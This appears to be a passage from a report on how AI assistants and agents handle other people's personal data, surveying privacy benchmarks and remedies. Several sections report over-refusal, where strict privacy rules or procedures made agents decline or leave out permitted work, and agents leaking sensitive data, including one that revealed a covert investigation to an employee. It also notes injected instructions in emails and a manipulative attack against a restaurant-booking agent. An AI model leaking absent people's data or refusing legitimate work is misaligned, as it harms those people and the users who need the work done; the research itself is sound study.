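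A paid carer might paste in a client's notes to ask a medical question. The carer's employer may forbid this, and the assistant can't check. The assistant can answer the question and add that it doesn't need the client's name or address.

### Leaked messages and records of abuse

A journalist may want to publish something because its subject wants it kept quiet, so the subject's objection can't settle whether an assistant should help. Hussain and colleagues mention a journalist in the WildChat data who shared WhatsApp messages containing other people's information to get help with an article. If leaked messages show a minister arranging a contract for a friend, an assistant should help the journalist put them in order, find contradictions and draft questions to the minister.

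The messages may also mention the minister's daughter's illness, which has nothing to do with the contract and should stay out of the draft. The person at greatest risk may be whoever leaked the messages, so the assistant should warn the journalist if a quoted phrase or time stamp could reveal who that was. Anyone can claim to be a journalist, but this matters little when the assistant is only summarising material the user supplies. The assistant should be much more reluctant to work out who is behind an anonymous account in the messages, because whether it should help with that depends on the claim being true.

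Someone documenting abuse needs the details that an assistant would usually leave out. A record such as "my partner was unkind in the spring" is of little use to a lawyer. The assistant should keep names, dates, injuries and exact words, and separate what the user saw from what she concluded. The abuser's wish to hide what he did to her carries very little weight.

A record of the conversation may put the user in more danger than the man she is discussing. Chen and colleagues report that people who shared accounts could see one another's prompts, and that private prompts about disagreements could later be used in a confrontation. The assistant should therefore tell her once, early on, that anyone with access to her account may be able to read the conversation. It should save nothing about the conversation to memory unless she asks.

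An abuser can tell the same story as a victim, with the roles reversed, and ask where his "abuser" now lives, saying he wants to keep away. The assistant can help both of them plan for safety, keep records and contact the police or a support service, none of which requires it to find an address. If a court needs one, the user can ask a lawyer or the court how to proceed.

### "That's me"

Users sometimes claim to be the person the information is about. A user might give a full name and ask the assistant to find "my" address online, or someone might write to Ana's assistant claiming to be Daniel and ask what her emails say about him. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which agents that had served someone over a long period accepted superficial cues as proof of their owner's identity.

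The assistant can't verify such a claim from the conversation, but it can compare what happens if the claim is true with what happens if it is false. Let $p$ be the probability that the user is telling the truth, $B$ the benefit to an honest user and $H$ the harm that an impostor could do. Answering is worthwhile only if

$$pB > (1 - p)H.$$

If the possible harm is a hundred times the benefit, $p$ has to be above 99%. Nobody knows $p$ that precisely, but rough values of $B$ and $H$ are often enough to decide. A user who says "this is my CV, please improve it" could be lying, but the lie would do little harm. Someone who asks for their own home address gains almost nothing from the answer, since people generally know where they live, but a stalker posing as them would gain a great deal.

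Honest users also need to find out what strangers can learn about them. The assistant can explain how to search for their own details and request removal. It could also name the websites that list an address without repeating the address, although even that would tell an impostor where to look.

The assistant shouldn't ask for proof of identity in the chat, because it can't reliably check a photographed passport and would then have a copy of it. Where identity matters, the provider should verify it outside the conversation, through a login with permissions attached, so that a user can't get information from Ana's mailbox just by saying he is Daniel.

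### Can models tell who is affected?

An assistant can protect an absent person only if it detects that the person is affected. Hussain and colleagues built IDP-Bench to test this. They took descriptions of privacy violations from an existing dataset and had a language model rewrite them so that each involved data about several people, such as a group chat, a shared calendar or meeting notes. This produced 97 usable scenarios, each seven sentences long. They gave the tested models the first six sentences and a vague instruction to share something, but withheld the seventh, which stated what sharing would reveal about the secondary subjects (the other people the data covers).

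The eight open models answered nine questions at three levels, with five wordings of each question. The largest Qwen model and the largest Llama model each graded all the answers, including its own.

| Level | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Understanding the context | Who is sending the data? | Seven models scored at least 88%. |
| 1. Understanding the context | Who are the secondary subjects? | Seven scored below 74%. The best reached about 80%. |
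| 1. Understanding the context | What would the data reveal about them? | Scores ranged from 48% to 95%, depending on the model and the grader. |
| 2. Recognising co-ownership | Does the data belong to several people? | Six scored above 90%. The smallest scored about 4%. |
| 3. Judging appropriateness | Would sharing it be appropriate? | Five scored below 77%. The two largest Qwen models scored 91% to 96%. |

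The other four questions at the first level asked for the main data subject, the recipient, the type of information and the transmission principle.

Most of the models could detect that several people had a stake in the data, but they were worse at identifying those people. An assistant has to identify Daniel before it can consider whether he would mind. The number of secondary subjects made almost no difference to accuracy, so the difficulty doesn't seem to come from long lists of names.

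Since the expected verdict on appropriateness was always "No", Hussain and colleagues checked whether models judged better when they had correctly identified the secondary subjects. With one of the graders, average accuracy rose only from 76.9% to 77.3%. In a smaller test they ran on 17 scenarios written by a different model, the smallest Qwen model never recognised that the data belonged to several people, yet it objected to sharing it every time.

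IDP-Bench therefore can't detect over-refusal, such as declining to help Ana write to her brother's debt adviser. It also tests only how models answer questions, not what they do when they can send messages. The models tested are from the older Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, so the results are weak evidence about current assistants.

*Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (2026) provides some evidence about over-refusal. The researchers put an agent in a virtual world with several people and gave it their profiles. The people then asked the agent about one another. With no privacy instruction, in 47.5% of the relevant exchanges the agent disclosed something that the other person had not said aloud. The researchers then tried two instructions.

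| Instruction | Disclosed something unsaid | Answered from what the person had said |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.5% | 75.0% |
| Use only what a person has said aloud | 24.4% | 61.5% |
| Each profile is confidential to its owner; say you don't know about anything unsaid | 8.8% | 20.5% |

The strict instruction cut disclosures by about 16 percentage points and acceptable answers by 41 points compared with the milder one. It didn't forbid those answers, but the model mostly stopped discussing the other person. Only about 40 questions were acceptable to answer, so the exact figures are uncertain. Even so, the result is a good reason to write rules about particular disclosures, such as telling someone a fact they don't already know, and to test whether the model still answers everything else.

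### The debts of Ana's brother

Suppose Ana first asks how to help her brother without ruining herself. The assistant should discuss the debts as fully as she likes, including what he owes, to whom, and which debts are most urgent. It can suggest that she ask him before she phones any creditors, because he may not want her to, and they may refuse to talk to her without his permission.

Ana then uploads a bank statement her brother gave her and asks for a repayment plan. It shows frequent payments to a betting website. The assistant should mention them, because a plan that ignored them would probably fail and Ana can see them herself. It should describe them as spending the plan has to account for. It shouldn't tell her that her brother is a gambling addict, because the statement can't establish that, but it can suggest she ask him about the payments.

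When they finish, the assistant shouldn't save the debts on its own initiative. If Ana wants to continue next week, it can ask whether to keep the repayment plan until she's finished with it. She can't consent for her brother, so the assistant should keep as little as the plan requires, use it only for that purpose and delete it afterwards. The betting payments can go into the plan as a monthly sum without the name of the website. If she asks for birthday present ideas for him in the meantime, the assistant needn't bring up the debts, because she knows about them and can set her own budget.

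In Ana's message to her team, "family reasons" is enough. If she replies, "No, tell them about the debts, or they'll think I'm on holiday", the assistant should ask whether her brother would mind. If she says he jokes about his debts with half the team, the assistant should include them. If she doesn't know, it can suggest "I'm helping a relative with something urgent", so that the team won't think she's on holiday. If she says he would hate it but she wants the debts mentioned anyway, the assistant should leave them out, tell her so and finish the rest of the message. She can still add them herself.

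## Handling personal data found in tool results

Ana chose to tell her assistant about her brother's debts, but neither she nor Daniel chose to tell it Daniel's salary. The assistant found the figure in a message from the finance department while searching Ana's mailbox for people who had worked on the budget, and it has no other context for the figure.

An agent, meaning an assistant that carries out a task over several steps with tools such as mail search and a web browser, finds a lot of personal data in the results. A mail search for "budget" might return a payslip, a supplier's bank details and a colleague's apology for missing a meeting because of a miscarriage. These messages come from different senders, concern different people and were written for different purposes, but the agent receives them in one list.

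Ana's permission to search the mailbox allows the assistant to read those messages, but not necessarily to pass them on, because that sends the information to a new recipient. Shared agents make it easy to confuse the two. According to Notion's *Custom Agents security features*, anyone who can use an agent might get information through it that they couldn't access directly. If Ana connected her mailbox to an agent that her whole team can message, Daniel's colleagues could learn his salary by asking about the budget. Notion warns people before they share an agent that can reach sensitive material such as email, and asks them to confirm. The warning helps Ana notice what she is sharing, but the process doesn't include asking Daniel for his consent.

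### Where an agent can leak

An agent can disclose something at almost every step of a task, often long before it produces anything for the user to check.

| Step | What the agent might do | How data could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Search the web for Daniel's full name and "salary band" to make sense of an email | The search engine receives his name and the subject of his pay. |
| Read | Open a personalised link in a message | The website learns that someone opened the link, and whose copy it was. |
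| Reason | Subtract one pay total from another | Nobody else learns the result yet, but the agent now has a fact that no message stated. |
| Write | Paste the finance email below Ana's message as background | Daniel's colleagues can scroll down to his salary. |
| Call the next tool | Upload a spreadsheet to an online chart maker | The service receives every column, even if the chart shows only one. |
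| Store | Save Daniel's salary in memory or in a working file | The figure can turn up in a later task with no sign of where it came from. |

If Ana checks only the final message, she can catch the pasted email but not the web search or the upload. She may also have little reason to look if the task succeeded. *PrivacyFlow* (Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot study with OpenClaw, a program that lets a language model operate a user's apps. The study found 87 privacy failures in 240 steps, and in 67 of them the agent had completed the task. In one case, the agent had to schedule a meeting to dismiss an employee, and it revealed a covert investigation to that employee. This mistake is easy to make in calendar descriptions and group threads, because everyone invited can read them.

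Some web pages and emails also contain instructions from people who want the agent to send them data. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec told the assistant to ignore such instructions by default. An agent that has read less can also leak less data if such an attack succeeds. But all the leaks in the table can happen without an attacker.

### What to do with a fact nobody offered

An agent can avoid some of these problems by retrieving less, since it can't leak a message it never opened. It can list senders and subject lines first, then open only the messages that look useful. But it may miss something the user needs, because people write important things under dull subject lines. Staab and colleagues noticed that GPT-5.4 often read only one or two emails before making a plan, while Gemini models explored more and generally lost less of their usefulness under the same privacy procedure. They didn't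 test whether reading more caused the difference. Still, it seems better to limit an agent to relevant messages than to a fixed number.

The agent should usually ignore irrelevant personal data it has read, such as Daniel's salary. Occasionally, though, keeping quiet would leave the user or the person the data describes worse off. If the agent notices that a spreadsheet of salaries is open to the whole company, it should tell Ana so that she can alert the owner. It can do this without quoting anyone's pay.

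An agent can also use a fact without mentioning it. Suppose it sees in Ana's calendar that a colleague has chemotherapy on Tuesdays, and it proposes Wednesday for the planning day. The colleague can attend, and nobody learns anything new about her health. The drawback is that Ana won't know to correct a mistake, such as the agent relying on an old entry for treatment that has ended. If she asks why the agent chose Wednesday, it should tell her, since the entry is in her own calendar. If a teammate asks in a shared channel, it's accurate and sufficient to say that Tuesday doesn't suit everyone.

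Deciding when an agent should tell users what it has found is harder if they already have full access to the data. Refusing to tell Ana what is in her own mailbox would do little to protect Daniel, because she can open the email herself. But her mailbox may hold thirty thousand messages, many of which she hasn't noticed, and an agent that offered her a list of interesting facts about her colleagues would change what she knows about them. The agent should therefore answer her questions about her own messages, but volunteer other people's private details only when she needs them.

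Public information raises a similar problem. Suppose a father wants to check the woman who will teach his children the piano. Her qualifications and references are relevant, but a broad search for her name might also return race results, a relative's obituary and a photograph of her front door. Those pages were meant for different readers, and a table that combined them could show for the first time where she lives and when she is out. Leaving those details out of the answer would help, but searching music schools and professional registers in the first place would be better.

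If the agent asks the user instead, and the data is about somebody else, it should ask what is normally shared rather than ask for permission. "Does your team already see each other's pay?" is a better question for Ana than "May I share Daniel's salary?", because she may know what her team shares but can't give permission on Daniel's behalf.

Redaction lets people share a document while withholding part of it, but the redaction can itself reveal personal data. If a column headed "Pay rises" has a black bar beside Daniel's name, readers can infer that he got one. Staab and colleagues' system tries four measures in order: leave the item out, make it less precise, mask it, and only then ask the user. Leaving it out takes priority whenever a vague or masked version would still reveal something.

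### From PrivacyLens to agents at work

PrivacyLens (Shao and colleagues, 2024) was an early test of whether agents act on what they seem to know about privacy. According to Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), it expands privacy norms into short stories and then into records of an agent at work. Models answer questions about what is appropriate and also take an action. Staab and colleagues cite it as evidence that agents often disclose sensitive information even in simple settings, although they understand privacy boundaries in the abstract. A developer therefore can't judge an agent's behavior by asking it about privacy. But PrivacyLens gave the model all the context in advance and scored one final action, so the agent never had to decide what to look for or what to open.

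*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, April 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and Huazhong University of Science and Technology, presents 125 workplace tasks in which an employee asks an agent to send somebody information. The recipient can be a superior, a subordinate, a peer, someone in another part of the organisation or an outsider. In each task, the agent can retrieve four items that the recipient needs and four that the recipient shouldn't get. A language model simulates the email, chat and calendar tools, and the sensitive items are mixed with harmless text, as they might be in a real meeting transcript.

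Fu and colleagues measured the share of sensitive items that the agent disclosed, the share of tasks in which it disclosed at least one, and the share of needed items that it passed on.

| Model | Sensitive items disclosed | Tasks with any leak | Needed items passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | 15.8% | 53.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8.4% | 21.3% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 8.8% | 21.3% | 87.4% |
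| GPT-5 | 11.2% | 27.8% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.1% | 25.9% | 94.6% |
| o3 | 13.4% | 32.2% | 92.8% |
| Kimi-K2 | 14.6% | 31.1% | 96.2% |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 22.0% | 42.6% | 87.7% |
| Grok-3 | 26.7% | 50.9% | 95.0% |

DeepSeek-R1 leaked the least, but it also left out nearly half of what the recipient needed. Across models and types of recipient, agents that passed on more of the needed items also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of 0.40. The trade-off isn't fixed, though, since GPT-4o and Qwen-2.5 passed on almost the same share of needed items, but Qwen-2.5 disclosed two and a half times as many sensitive ones.

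The agents leaked significantly more to superiors than to subordinates. GPT-5 disclosed something sensitive in 36% of messages to superiors and 24% of messages to subordinates, and Grok-3 did so in 64% and 32%. The agents generally leaked less to people outside the company than to people inside it. Models may have learned to be careful with obvious outsiders, but a manager can do an employee more harm with a private fact than most outsiders can.

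GPT-5.2 generated the test material and also judged the results. People agreed with its labels for which items were needed or sensitive in 82.5% to 95% of cases, and with its judgements about disclosure in 83% to 91%. Given these disagreements and the small set of 125 tasks, the smaller differences in the table don't mean much.

### Do stronger models leak less?

Fu and colleagues report in CI-Work that neither larger models nor more reasoning fixed the problem, and that larger models sometimes leaked more. This gives little reason to expect that better models will solve it by themselves, although all the models in their table are now old.

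Guo and colleagues tested newer agents in October 2026 with AgentCIScope, a benchmark of 936 tasks in 11 working applications, including Gmail, Google Docs and WhatsApp. The tasks contain 2,771 pieces of information that the agent should protect. As in CIMemories, a piece of information counted only if a language model played three characters and agreed in each role that it should be protected. A further check compared each case with the text of a privacy law or policy.

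Guo and colleagues never requested protected information in their instructions, but they worded them to make leaks more likely. Some instructions were to write a briefing that readers could understand without other documents, and others were to write a reusable template. Office workers routinely make requests like these, and both kinds make an agent more likely to include too much. In one example, someone in a personnel department asked GPT-6 Astra to send an update about a job candidate. The model found a background check among the files and unnecessarily disclosed it to the hiring manager.

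The researchers tested 12 agents, combining eight models with four agent frameworks (the software that connects a model to its tools). Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code leaked least often, in 32.5% of tasks, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's framework leaked most often, in 94.4%. The same model's leak rate could differ by more than 10 percentage points between frameworks. Repeating each task five times raised the leak rates by 4 to 19 points. Guo and colleagues conclude that being good at completing tasks doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect the context.

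Agents protected some kinds of information much better than others. On average they leaked credit card details in 17.1% of cases and Social Security numbers in 29.4%, but booking details in 76.5% and personal preferences in 84.7%. A card number looks private in any context, while a hotel booking may need to be kept only from certain people. Leaking a preference for an aisle seat usually does little harm, so the overall leak rates make the agents look more dangerous than they are. But a hotel booking can reveal an affair or a job interview, and the agent has to work that out from the context.

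Gemini 3.8 Flash performed worst in AgentCIScope but had the best privacy score of six unaided agents in a benchmark by Staab and colleagues from the same month. It avoided leaks in 89.5% of tasks, while GPT-5.4 and the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro each avoided them in 83.4%. The tasks didn't use AgentCIScope's tempting instructions. The researchers also used other Gemini models to write the tasks and judge the answers, which may have raised Flash's score. A good score on one benchmark may not carry over to another, so someone choosing a model for an agent should test it on tasks like the ones it will do.

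### PrivacyFlow

Staab and colleagues built a benchmark called PrivacyBench. A different benchmark with the same name appeared in December 2025, so scores from the two aren't comparable. Their version, from October, has 5,873 tasks in 986 sequences. Each sequence follows one user through four to eight tasks as new emails, calendar entries and notes arrive. Every sensitive fact has a list of the people allowed to know it. The agent can't see the list, and no message is labeled "confidential" or anything similar, but every task can be done without a leak.

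PrivacyFlow is the researchers' remedy. It makes an agent plan what to share before it acts, using prompts and no extra training.

1. The agent rates the sensitivity of each item. The highest of the four levels is for sensitive data about people other than the user.
2. It breaks the task into steps and notes the provenance of each item, meaning who created it, in what context and for what purpose. It also notes whom the item concerns and what each recipient already knows.
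3. It works out what each recipient could infer from the new information.
4. It checks every planned flow against the norms of the original context, including flows to tools along the way.
5. It goes ahead, blocks the action or consults the user. It may revise the plan first.

A second agent then carries out the approved plan.

PrivacyFlow deliberately treats other people's data more strictly than the user's own. It blocks high-risk flows of other people's information, however useful they would be. This rule works well for Daniel's salary, but its results depend heavily on how the agent rates the risk. If the agent rated a father's list of medicines as high-risk, it would refuse to send the list to the hospital treating him.

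The table compares ordinary agents with the same models using PrivacyFlow. Task success runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | Sequences without a leak | Average task success | No leak and every task fully done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.6% → 81.7% | 0.85 → 0.76 | 21.1% → 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 52.9% → 75.1% | 0.97 → 0.94 | 46.1% → 54.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.8% → 68.8% | 0.96 → 0.91 | 32.9% → 42.2% |
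| GPT-5.4 | 38.3% → 75.3% | 0.92 → 0.77 | 26.8% → 19.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 13.0% → 58.8% | 0.89 → 0.78 | 7.7% → 15.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 14.6% → 69.8% | 0.90 → 0.72 | 9.5% → 12.4% |

Small risks add up over a sequence, as they did over repeated drafts in CIMemories. If Gemini 3.8 Flash's mistakes were independent, it would get through six tasks without a leak about 51% of the time, close to the measured 52.9%. Its leaks therefore seem fairly evenly spread rather than concentrated in a few very difficult sequences.

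PrivacyFlow reduced leaks for every model. A prompt telling the agent to preserve the user's privacy did much less. Staab and colleagues tested such a prompt on three models, and the share of tasks without a leak changed by at most 3.2 percentage points for each. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, that share fell. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the prompt reduced task success as much as PrivacyFlow did, without improving privacy.

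The last column shows less improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was hardly more likely to complete every task in a sequence without a leak, and GPT-5.4 became less likely to. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, PrivacyFlow fixed 382 leaks and introduced 57, but it also caused 240 new task failures. In 201 of those, neither version of the agent had leaked anything, so the failure didn't improve privacy. Most of the 201 were incomplete actions, such as an email without an essential detail. The agent did nothing in only 23 of them, mostly because it refused, so a test that counted only outright refusals would miss most of these failures.

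Consulting the user raised the scores. When approved consultations counted as passes, the share of GPT-5.4's sequences with no leak and at least half of the work done rose from 69.9% to 98.2%. That gain is suspect because GPT-5.4 consulted the user in 89.4% of tasks, and the "user" was another language model that accepted most of what it saw. Real people would soon get tired of being asked so often. Gemini 3.1 Pro consulted the user in about a quarter of tasks, and its share rose from 67.8% to 79.9%.

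The scoring also treats a user's approval as enough to authorise a disclosure, even of somebody else's data.

PrivacyFlow is also slow. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, it took about 3.9 times as long per sequence and used 2.9 times as much text. That may be acceptable for an agent that works overnight, but few people would wait that long for a two-line email.

### Provenance labels in practice

Emails rarely specify who else may read them, so PrivacyFlow has to infer most of the provenance. Staab and colleagues examined 200 tasks in which it still leaked data. In 63% of them, the first error occurred in the planning step, where the agent selects and labels the data, and in another 27% it occurred in the initial sensitivity rating. In one case, a customs broker asked broadly for technical specifications, and the agent took this as permission to send a secret formula.

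The agent can also label an item correctly but misjudge how much a vague version of it reveals. For example, if the agent mentions only "medical hardship" to a hospital that is owed money, the hospital can still look up the person's clinical records.

Some labels don't require guessing, because a mail system records who sent a message, when, and to whom. An ordinary program could compare the recipients of the original email with the recipients of the new one and flag anyone who is about to see the information for the first time. New recipients aren't necessarily a problem, since people pass on information at work all day. But the comparison takes little computation, and the agent can use it to decide where to look more closely.

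A program can also enforce labels. Staab and colleagues describe FIDES, a system that labels data by confidentiality and uses the labels to control where an agent may send it. In PrivacyFlow, by contrast, the list of approved data is only guidance that the agent carrying out the plan can depart from. Enforcement works well for items such as Social Security numbers, where the rule is simple, but less well for the colleague's chemotherapy, which her manager may need to know about and the rest of the team may not.

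### OpenAI's dots

Dots, which OpenAI announced on 29 September 2026, are agents that keep working when the user is away. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own cloud computer and browser, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and carries context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. A dot could therefore read a fact in a private mailbox and use it minutes later in a channel the whole team reads.

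OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) says that users choose which apps to connect and what a dot may do on its own. Users can also set custom rules, and a separate check runs before a dot acts. Keverenge reports that dots ask for approval before sensitive actions. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* lists access and permissions separately from the review and approval of actions, which fits the difference between reading information and passing it on.

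A separate check is promising because PrivacyFlow also separates the decision to share from the act of sharing, and leaks less as a result. How much such a check protects absent people depends on what it is designed to detect. Approval leaves a gap because it comes from the user rather than the absent person. Ana may glance at a long message, see that the dates are right and press the button. She would be more likely to notice the problem if the approval screen showed, "This message gives Daniel's salary to five people who weren't on the original email."

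Approval may also come too late for some leaks. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes another product for businesses, in which actions that change something need human approval by default, although the person who sets up the agent can alter this. A web search changes nothing, so such a rule might let through a query that contains somebody's name and diagnosis, which is why queries to outside services need their own check.

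Regulators have begun to ask about people who don't use the agent. Before Meta launched its Muse agent in the UK, the Information Commissioner's Office told the company that users and the wider public must be able to understand and control how Muse uses their data (*Statement on UK launch of Meta Muse*, 2026). Meta also agreed to a voluntary monitoring and reporting scheme. The wider public presumably includes people like Daniel, but it is much less clear how he could control the use of his data when he doesn't know that an agent has read about him.

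### Daniel's salary

Ana's assistant has to find out who has already worked on the budget. It lists the senders and subject lines of recent messages and opens an email from the finance department called "Budget, second draft". According to the email, Marta prepared the first draft. The email also includes Daniel's salary further down. The assistant can record what it knows about that figure.

| Question | Answer | How the assistant knows |
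|---|---|---|
| Who sent it? | The finance department | The mail system |
| Who received it? | Only Ana | The mail system |
| Whom does it concern? | Daniel | The text of the email |
| What was it for? | Probably planning next year's staff costs | An inference |
| Does Ana's request need it? | No | A judgement about the task |

The assistant should use Marta's name and ignore the salary. Marta's work on the budget is also personal data from a tool result, but her colleagues would expect Ana to mention it, and it helps whoever takes over. The assistant shouldn't paste the finance email below the message or save the salary in its memory. Before attaching the budget file, it should check whether the file has a sheet of individual salaries.

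The assistant doesn't need to tell Ana that it left the salary out. She brought up her brother's debts but not the salary, and a note would only draw her attention to it.

Later, Ana might ask, "What does Daniel earn?" The assistant should answer, because the finance department sent her the information, she manages the team, and only she will see the reply. It should also give the date of the email, in case the figure has changed. If the email began, "Sent to you by mistake, please delete," the assistant should instead tell her about that request and not quote the figure, because the sender didn't mean her to have it.

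If she asks the assistant to send Daniel's salary to the whole team, it should decline that part because the message would reveal his pay to his colleagues. If she wants to discuss his pay with him, the assistant can help her write to him alone.

Ana might also ask the assistant to send the team the total cost of salaries, which could be a normal part of discussing a budget. The assistant can include Daniel's salary in the total without showing it. But suppose the total is €310,000, and Ana also wants to show that the team would cost €262,000 without Daniel's post. Anyone could then subtract to find that he earns €48,000. The assistant should point this out to her and send only the first total.

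## Training a model to make the distinction

Ana's assistant has to make judgements like these many times a day, usually without a reminder. Developers have tried four ways to get a model to make them well. Instructions change only what the model reads, and a separate checker or filter controls what enters or leaves the model. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the model itself.

### Instructions and reasoning prompts

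The easiest method is to ask the model to be discreet. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) added a privacy instruction to 200 tasks in which an agent writes a message using tool results and memories. The share of tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 leaked private information fell from 34.1% to 22.8%, but the share in which it left out something the task needed rose from 10.8% to 16.5%. With the instruction, all six commercial models produced more replies that avoided both mistakes. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, leaked in 63% of tasks with or without the instruction.

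Even when instructed to protect privacy, agents can still leak information they are able to identify as private. *Privacy in Action* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested a model that had been given a privacy instruction. The model identified private information 98% of the time when asked about it, but leaked some in 33.1% of cases when it had to act. In the cases where it leaked information, its reasoning rarely mentioned privacy. One example was "All information is relevant, I'm gonna draft an email now".

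A more structured prompt makes the model reason about privacy before it writes. *Contextual Integrity in LLMs via Reasoning and Reinforcement Learning* (Lan et al., 2025) tested a prompt that tells models to decide whether sharing each personal detail is necessary, helpful, optional or inappropriate. On PrivacyLens, the test of agents' actions, the prompt reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's leak rate from 29.0% to 19.7%, but its helpfulness also fell, from 2.75 to 2.31 on a scale from 0 to 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaked less and became slightly more helpful. Among small open models, Mistral-7B's helpfulness fell from 1.78 to 1.17, while Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B became a little more helpful. The effect on helpfulness therefore depends on the model, and a developer has to measure it.

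### Checkers and filters

Wang and colleagues' remedy, PrivacyChecker, makes the model judge each information flow separately. The model lists every flow the task would involve and describes each by the five parameters of contextual integrity. It approves or rejects each one with a short reason, then writes the message using only the approved flows. Developers can put these steps in the agent's general instructions, build them into one tool such as email, or run them as a separate tool that must approve a message before the agent sends it.

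On PrivacyLens, PrivacyChecker cut GPT-4o's leak rate from 33.1% to 8.3% and DeepSeek-R1's from 36.1% to 7.3%. Helpfulness fell by a little over 0.2 points for each model. Writing the judgements down was important, particularly for a weaker model. When Qwen3-14B judged the flows without writing its judgements down, its leak rate rose from 15.9% to 30.6%.

The researchers also examined all 36 of DeepSeek-R1's remaining leaks. In 18 of them, the model had listed the flow correctly but wrongly approved it. In 11, it had rejected the flow and then included the information anyway. It had missed the flow in only 3, and the other 4 were mostly problems with the scoring. A program that enforced the model's own verdicts could fix the 11, but better judgement would not.

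Agents leaked more when they had to find the information themselves. With only a privacy instruction, OpenAI's o3 leaked in 17.4% of cases when it received a prepared record and in 26.3% when it had to search Gmail and Notion. Running PrivacyChecker as a separate tool reduced the leak rate for searches to 5.3%. In 36 harder cases, which used three tools and two agents, o3 still leaked 16.7% of the time with the checker in its instructions.

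An earlier design, *AirGapAgent* (Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024), relies less on the model's restraint because it limits what the model can see. It divides the work between two models. The first, the minimiser, reads the user's task and all her data before any outsider is involved, and selects what the task needs. The second talks to the outside recipient and sees only that selection. If the recipient reasonably needs something else, the agent can ask the user.

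AirGapAgent resists manipulation because its second model can't reveal data it never received. In one attack, the other party to a restaurant booking claims that aliens will attack the Earth unless the agent reveals the user's age. An ordinary Gemini Ultra agent protected 94.4% of private data without an attack, but only 45.2% under such attacks. AirGapAgent still protected 96.7%. However, even without an attack, it correctly provided only 88.7% of the data a task needed, compared with 98.9% for the ordinary agent. With GPT-4, this difference was less than one percentage point.

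This kind of filter needs a clear task. When the minimiser was given only the general area, such as health, and not the particular appointment, average privacy protection fell from 96.8% to 68.6%.

The test was also easier than Ana's mailbox because its data came as a list of fields. In the mailbox, Marta's name and Daniel's salary are in the same email, so a filter would have to select individual facts. If it passed or blocked whole messages, it would either expose the salary or hide the name that Ana needs. And every fact in the test concerned the user, so the minimiser never had to protect anyone else's data.

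### Fine-tuning on examples

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on requests paired with good replies, so that it becomes more likely to write similar replies. *It Takes Two* (2026), by researchers at KAIST and DeepAuto.ai, tested this with examples that Lan and colleagues had created. A large model read the reasons for sharing or withholding each detail and wrote a reply to each request. A smaller model then learned to imitate the replies without seeing the reasons.

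Training raised the share of replies that included everything required and nothing forbidden from 26.0% to 43.3% for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, but only from 36.2% to 40.0% for the version without reasoning. The latter's leak rate on PrivacyLens hardly changed. The researchers suspect that the smaller model learned to continue the large model's text and did worse when it had to continue its own.

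Their alternative was to have the model learn from two copies of itself. One copy receives reasons for sharing the necessary details, and the other receives reasons for withholding the rest. The model replies without seeing either set of reasons, and training moves it towards what both copies would have written. This raised the score of the version without reasoning to 55.3% and cut its PrivacyLens leak rate from 56.6% to 47.1%. Over 48 CIMemories tasks, it disclosed fewer than 5% of the facts it should have withheld, compared with about 26% before training.

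Explaining why details were permitted or forbidden worked better than only listing them. When the researchers gave the two copies only the names of the details, the reasoning version's replies were fully correct 45.2% of the time, compared with 57.3% with explanations. Someone preparing examples for Ana's assistant should therefore write "her team doesn't need to know why she is away" and not just mark the debts as forbidden.

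*Privacy Collapse* (2026) reports that even benign fine-tuning for another purpose can also break a model's contextual privacy. A company that fine-tunes a well-behaved assistant for its own needs should therefore repeat the privacy tests afterwards.

### Reinforcement learning with a list of words

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Lan and colleagues had GPT-4 create 729 examples covering ten areas of life, such as health care, work and friendship. Each example contains a task and an unlabeled mix of details, some of which the assistant must share and others it must withhold. The researchers used 590 examples for training, 66 for choosing the best version of the model and 73 for testing.

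*Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026), a dissertation that includes this work as a chapter, gives the reward as

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the reply breaks the required format} \\[4pt] \dfrac{|A_{\text{present}}|}{|A|} - \dfrac{|D_{\text{present}}|}{|D|} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $A$ is the set of keywords the reply should contain, and $D$ is the set it shouldn't contain. $A_{\text{present}}$ and $D_{\text{present}}$ are the subsets that appear in the answer. The format requires the model to write its reasoning first and its answer separately, and the program looks for keywords only in the answer.

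Suppose that Ana's message must contain "Thursday", "Friday", "budget" and "planning day", and must not contain "diabetes", "debts" or "48,000".

| Reply | Required | Forbidden | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and clean | 4 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Complete, but mentions the debts | 4 of 4 | 1 of 3 | 1 − 1/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| Refusal in the correct format | 0 of 4 | 0 of 3 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Complete, with all three secrets | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

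The formula strongly discourages refusing. Telling the team about the debts earns two thirds of the full reward, and revealing all three secrets scores no worse than declining to write the message. Training makes a reply more likely if it scores above the average of its group. The first three replies average about 0.56, so if the model wrote only those, the reply that leaks the debts would become more likely too. It would become less likely once the model wrote enough clean replies to push the average above 0.67.

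Lan and colleagues note that developers can shift the balance by weighting the two parts of the formula differently. In this example, one leak would be worse than a refusal only if the penalty counted more than three times as much as the reward.

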